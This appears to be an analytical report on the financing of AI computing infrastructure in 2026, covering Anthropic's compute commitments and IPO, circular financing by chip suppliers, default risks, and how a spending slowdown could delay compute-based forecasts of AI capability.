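Anthropic's stock market filing gives the clearest view of a lab's side of these contracts. By November 10, the company had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with the rest running to 2045.

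Anthropic's contracts vary in how firm they are. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it doesn't use the capacity. These payments come due only as the suppliers deliver it. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can leave each agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it, though it can also cancel undelivered parts of Microsoft's.

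Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are much looser. They are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but after early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX therefore bears more of the risk that Anthropic's demand falls, while Anthropic could lose the capacity if SpaceX cancels.

The $70.7 billion due in the first year is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Payments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year. If computing continued to cost 59 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year to cover these payments, more than two and a half times the third-quarter pace. That is plausible for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but growth has slowed sharply.

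Customers have promised Anthropic far less than it has promised its suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customer contracts guaranteed about $10.8 billion of future revenue in June. That is about 4% of the minimum Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The company has been offering discounts for multi-year commitments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that it plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand falls short.

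### Suppliers that finance their customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products. If a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI lab and the lab spends it all on chips, the chip company reports $10 billion of sales. But it has only got back the cash it invested, and it has paid to make the chips. In return it owns shares in the lab, and their value depends on whether the lab can find paying customers.

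Nvidia's deals with OpenAI are the most prominent example, but Nvidia has invested much less than was announced. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's data centers. By February 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling that figure "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Nvidia took a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

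In July, press reports described a new arrangement in which Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data center. By mid-August the guarantee had shrunk to under $120 billion, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). A guarantee costs Nvidia no cash unless OpenAI fails to pay, but if that happened, Nvidia would probably be losing chip sales at the same time.

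Nvidia also invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and put cash into Nebius, both neoclouds that buy its chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *NVIDIA, A Little Bit of Money In* (2026).

Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement in March 2026 and offered to invest up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares and offered to invest another $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Zinner notes that Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and provides it with a credit line specifically for the rent.

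Critics argue that these deals inflate demand. The supplier's investment lets a customer buy more than it could otherwise afford, and investors may treat the resulting sales as evidence that the market is growing. The supplier then has more money and a higher share price, which make it easier to finance the next customer. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and took large losses when those customers failed.

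The opposing argument is that suppliers have long financed customers, as carmakers do with car loans. A chip company knows its customers' plans better than a bank does, and shares in a fast-growing lab may be a good investment in their own right. The investment can also be small compared with the supplier's sales. Nvidia's data center revenue was $75.2 billion in its quarter ending in April 2026, so its $30 billion stake in OpenAI equals about 10% of a year's data center revenue at that pace. Even if OpenAI spent all of it on Nvidia chips, other money would pay for most of Nvidia's sales.

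The $30 billion stake is therefore too small to explain the boom. The guarantee is harder to dismiss, because $120 billion would be about 40% of a year's sales. These figures also leave out the money from other investors that OpenAI uses to pay its suppliers.

### If a lab cannot pay

A hypothetical cloud provider buys $32 billion of chips, about enough for one gigawatt, and rents them all to one lab for $12 billion a year. It borrows $24 billion at 8% interest over five years, which costs $6 billion a year. It also pays $2 billion a year in rent for the building and $1.3 billion for electricity. That leaves $2.7 billion a year for the provider's shareholders, who put up the other $8 billion.

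After two years, the lab runs out of money and stops paying. The provider still owes rent and loan payments, so it looks for new customers. The lab's failure has left a lot of capacity empty, and prices have fallen by 40%. The provider now collects $7.2 billion a year but has to pay out $9.3 billion.

A hyperscaler could cover the $2.1 billion shortfall from its other businesses, at its shareholders' expense, but a neocloud might default. Its lenders would then take the two-year-old chips, with $15.5 billion of the loan still unpaid. If they sold the chips for $10 billion, they would lose $5.5 billion. The landlord would lose its tenant and might miss payments on its own construction loan. The sale would also push down the price of used chips, which would weaken the collateral behind every similar loan.

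Oracle is the large company closest to this position, because it owns the chips that OpenAI, which is losing money, uses at Abilene. It has a profitable software business to fall back on, but less room to borrow than the other hyperscalers.

If a provider loses its tenant, the outcome depends heavily on the market at the time. In the shortage of late 2026, the provider could probably find another quickly, as Crusoe did when Microsoft took the site next to Abilene. But if a large lab failed because customers were spending less on AI, other labs would have less use for the space too.

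### The autumn of 2026

Investors became more cautious in October. Meta's shares fell 7% on October 22 after it reported negative free cash flow, and Alphabet's shares had a record one-day fall a week later. Bond investors had shown milder signs of caution earlier in the year. They offered to buy 3.2 times as many bonds as Amazon was selling in March, but only 2.5 times as many in a later $25 billion sale, according to FactSet.

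The companies kept raising money anyway. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that in the last week of October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. Borrowing costs soared for neoclouds and other companies with weaker finances, Ma writes, and these companies may have to build less.

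The market strategist Ed Yardeni, whom Ma quotes, thinks that tighter financing could prolong the boom by discouraging wasteful projects. He expects the hyperscalers to remain able to raise money because their finances are strong, and their low debt supports that view. His argument is weaker for neoclouds, because lenders worried about the whole group may refuse sound projects along with wasteful ones.

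Anthropic then held the largest stock market debut on record. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but demand was so strong that it sold almost a fifth more, at $83 each, before the banks used their option to buy extra shares. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). This is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace.

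Anthropic's public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Anthropic (2026). Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. All seven make chips or sell computing power, so about 22% of the new money came from companies that stand to benefit when Anthropic spends it.

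Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees, enough to cover some 20 months of its computing commitments at the first year's rate without any revenue. The offering therefore makes an early default much less likely. It also shows that public investors were still willing to pay for AI growth three weeks after the October selloff. However, the shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026). Demand for a fast-growing lab's shares is also weak evidence of whether a neocloud can refinance its loans.

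### Where the risk is concentrated

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, argue that risk differs by layer of the AI industry, so it is a mistake to ask whether AI as a whole is a bubble. The leading chip companies have large profits and scarce products, though buyers may be ordering more than they need during the shortage. Hyperscalers have strong finances but may be overbuilding to protect their market position. Wang and Chen see more bubble-like behavior in speculative data center projects, highly valued private labs, and software companies with thin profits.

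Their paper reviews existing research and proposes a test, which they have not run. The test would compare share prices with estimates of future cash flow, look for prices rising explosively, measure hype and check whether data centers can pay for themselves. Each part has weaknesses. For example, prices can rise explosively because profits are doing the same, and cash flow estimates depend on assumptions about how long chips last. The ranking of layers is therefore an informed judgment, and events since May fit it only in part. Neoclouds' borrowing costs rose most, but Alphabet, one of the strongest companies, had its worst day ever.

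The layers also depend on each other. Chip companies sell to hyperscalers, which rent to labs, which rely partly on money from investors, including the chip companies. Wang and Chen propose testing whether risk is higher where demand depends on continued AI spending elsewhere. If it is, a chip company with strong sales still depends on the weaker companies further along the chain.

Central banks have focused on the growing role of debt. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected about half of the money to come from outside the companies, mostly through borrowing, and warned that losses on these loans could add to the risks to the financial system if share prices fell sharply. That warning is more relevant now that the companies have borrowed more and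 the hyperscalers' free cash flow has turned negative.

A collapse would probably spread differently from the 2008 crisis, which began with household mortgages. Wang and Chen argue that share prices and corporate spending would matter more than mortgages this time. A few AI companies make up a large part of the stock market, so a fall in their shares would reduce the value of retirement accounts. A cut in data center spending would hurt chip companies, builders and power equipment makers. But a gradual slowdown could have benefits. The consultancy Oxford Economics estimated in October that slower building would ease inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates.

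## What the spending means for forecasts based on computing power

Many forecasts of AI progress assume that computing power will keep growing as fast as it has since the boom began. If spending slows, new abilities may arrive later than these forecasts predict. How much later depends on how closely AI progress follows growth in computing power.

### From dollars to capability

Forecasters track compute partly because it is easier to observe than research ideas. Companies announce budgets and data centers years before anyone trains a model in them. Compute has also grown in step with capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 with the length of the tasks its models could complete, and finds that both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. This doesn't prove that one caused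 the other, but a causal link is plausible because more compute lets a lab train larger models and run more experiments.

Spending affects AI capability through several steps. A lab's total compute is its spending multiplied by the number of operations it gets per dollar. The lab uses some of that compute to serve customers and the rest for research, which includes training runs and experiments. Experiments lead to better algorithms, which achieve the same result with fewer operations. Many forecasters predict capability from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by this gain in algorithmic efficiency.

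Suppose a lab doubles its compute budget from $10 billion to $20 billion while improved chips give 1.3 times as many operations per dollar. Its total compute grows by a factor of 2.6. But it has more customers to serve, so the share left for research falls from 60% to 45%, and research compute only about doubles. If better algorithms also triple what each operation achieves, effective research compute rises almost sixfold.

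The research share is the hardest of these numbers for outsiders to find. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

### One lab's compute and the industry's

Industry spending is a poor guide to how much computing power any one lab uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total, but much of that ran their advertising and recommendation systems or served Google's cloud customers. The five labs together probably used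 less than half of the world total.

OpenAI's compute has also grown faster than the world's. It roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the global stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025 and forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would multiply by about 2.5 each year, and its compute would grow somewhat faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. These growth estimates may be too high, since the company was reconsidering its 2027 plans by November 2026.

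A lab can keep increasing its computing power for a while after industry spending levels off by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the global stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. For compute to keep quadrupling each year, the industry would then have to more than double its spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029. That would be feasible only if AI had greatly accelerated economic growth.

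### How spending forecasts fared

Forecasts of the spending itself have been too low. In 2025 many analysts expected growth to slow sharply in 2026, but it did not. In Vanguard's series for five hyperscalers, spending rose 73% in 2025, and the July consensus forecast for 2026 implied a further rise of 87%.

Current projections again show growth stopping, this time a year later. They have hyperscaler spending rising roughly 40% to 55%, from a forecast $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion in 2027, then staying in that range through 2030. Analysts made these forecasts with little company guidance for the later years, so the plateau may reflect caution more than any plan to stop expanding. The earlier projections of a plateau were wrong, which is another reason to doubt this one. But hyperscalers paid for the earlier growth mostly from their own cash flow, and they now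 need outside money to expand much further.

### Why larger projects take longer

In 2025 Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow even if investors stayed interested. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold larger computing cluster would earn, so investors prefer to pay for a smaller step, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one. Each step takes at least as long as its lead time, the delay between planning a project and deploying a model built with it. Larger projects have longer lead times because they run into constraints that take longer to overcome.

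| Main constraint | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

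Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that stock of compute was growing about 2.2 times a year. If the trend continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Longer lead times, which add up from one step to the next, would delay it to around 2035. The five-year delay is a rough figure. In their closing discussion, Edelman and Ho use eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and consider four months plausible.

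The slowdown had not appeared in OpenAI's spending by 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI. To get capacity sooner, OpenAI's partners started work at several sites at once, and Anthropic signed long contracts before it knew what the capacity would earn. Anthropic also rented xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, which was already running and held about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Renting a finished data center avoids the lead time, but it is possible only while other companies have spare capacity.

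Construction in 2026 ran into delays, though they don't clearly exceed the 2025 estimates. Edelman and Ho cited a plan to complete Stargate's Abilene campus in 2026, two years after construction began, and the campus appears to have met that date. They expected Meta's Hyperion to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, and Epoch AI's more recent projection is no later. The wait for gas turbines at Hyperion, the data center ban in Lordstown and the late deliveries to Microsoft are too few cases to show whether lead times are growing by a year per tenfold increase or by much less.

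### A model linking compute to task length

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long people with relevant skills take to complete various tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts the model's success rate at 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length here reflects how difficult a task is for people, not how long an AI can work on its own.

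The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon Y is a function F of effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A. F can take many forms. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute used for experiments, and λ determines how much progress speeds up when a lab runs more of them. β represents ideas getting harder to find, and a larger β means that each past improvement slows the next one more.

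Because ideas get harder to find, algorithms can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if experiments keep growing. In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, both parts of effective compute grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of research compute. Since time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a power law, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount.

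The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of research compute. Both rates are exponential, so if compute went from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its growth rate would halve and the time horizon would take twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other tests and measured the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. On logarithmic scales, a single slope for both families explained most of the variation within them, with an R-squared of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The R-squared rose to 0.949 when they adjusted for models trained on more or less data than was efficient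 for their size.

The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it tests only the first equation, so the claim that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress remains an assumption. The data also level off slightly at the top of that range. Allowing for diminishing returns improved the fit to 0.972 and increased the projected delay to one-week tasks under a slowdown from two years to seven.

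The main forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending to 2030 and assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate afterward. Compute stays near its historical trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. Under this forecast, AI first completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown.

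### If spending stopped growing

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of what a spending plateau would do. Suppose spending has been growing 70% a year and operations per dollar 40% a year. Newly bought compute then grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If spending stops growing, newly bought compute grows only as fast as chips improve, by a factor of 1.4 a year. A time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then take about 18 months to double.

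The 1.4 figure is uncertain. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would make the figure 1.3. But it estimates that newly installed compute grew 2.7 times in 2025, when hyperscaler spending rose about 70%, which implies a figure closer to 1.6.

The seven-month doubling time also needs updating, because it describes the whole period from 2019 to 2025 and progress has been faster recently. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's plot showed a doubling every four months before its latest revision. That revision, published in November 2026, added much longer tasks and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The table shows how both choices affect the result.

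| Yearly gain in operations per dollar | Growth in new compute, before and after | New doubling time, if it was 7 months | New doubling time, if it was 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.2 to 1.3 times | 21 months | 12 months |
| 1.4 times | 2.4 to 1.4 times | 18 months | 10 months |
| 1.6 times | 2.7 to 1.6 times | 15 months | 9 months |

The starting speed matters a lot. Going from 16-hour tasks to a working month of about 160 hours takes 3.3 doublings. That would take about 13 months at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, nearly three years if the doubling time stretches to 10 months, and five years at 18 months per doubling.

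A plateau in spending would probably take a few years to have its full effect, because old chips keep running. In the example with a 1.4-fold gain, the stock of compute would still grow about 1.8-fold in the first year of flat spending, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, if nobody retired any chips. A lab could soften the effect further by taking a larger share of the stock or moving chips from serving customers to research.

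### Whether AI can speed up its own development

The most important objection to the model is that its second equation leaves out labor. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, algorithms might improve faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules this out, and that the model holds only until AI labor starts to drive progress by itself.

One version of the model includes human researchers. With estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year, halving compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In this version, if spending growth fell from 70% to zero, AI would have to roughly triple the effective amount of research labor every year, on top of hiring, to keep the time horizon growing at its old pace.

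Evidence from Anthropic suggests AI may already be doing something like this. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

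This is strong evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about why. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Outsiders can't check the reasons for the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

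Doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that because algorithms are only one source of progress, they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The company reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day, from which Thomas Kwa of METR concluded more cautiously in July that coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

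A tenfold gain within a year or two would offset a plateau for that period. To offset a longer one, AI would have to keep multiplying research labor at a similar rate. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this judgment.

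Compute may also explain more of the acceleration than METR's estimate implies. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but labs also use compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to buy more compute so they can test more ideas. Counting this extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Anthropic's total compute costs rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to almost $10 billion in the third, which fits the argument, although much of that compute served customers.

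If Tadepalli is right, a spending slowdown would still hold back a lab whose researchers have plenty of AI help, because they would have more ideas than they could test. The evidence from Anthropic therefore makes it doubtful that progress is strictly proportional to compute, but it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. It is also weak evidence about work that is hard to grade. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

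### What a crash would change

A crash could raise or lower the amount of compute available to AI labs, depending on its cause. A fall in share prices alone would change forecasts only if companies then cut their building plans. If companies had built too much, the price of renting compute would fall. A 40% drop would let a lab with a fixed budget rent about 1.7 times as much compute, equivalent to two years of chip improvement at the historical rate. This would be a one-time gain, and labs that have committed to minimum payments under long contracts, as Anthropic has, would benefit less.

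A credit crisis would do more lasting damage to compute growth. Developers could finish some of the buildings already under way, so the supply of compute might keep rising for a year or two after lenders pulled back, and the shortage would follow. Large data centers have lead times of two to three years, so if lenders refused to finance new sites in 2027 and returned in 2029, those started in 2029 would open in 2031 or 2032.
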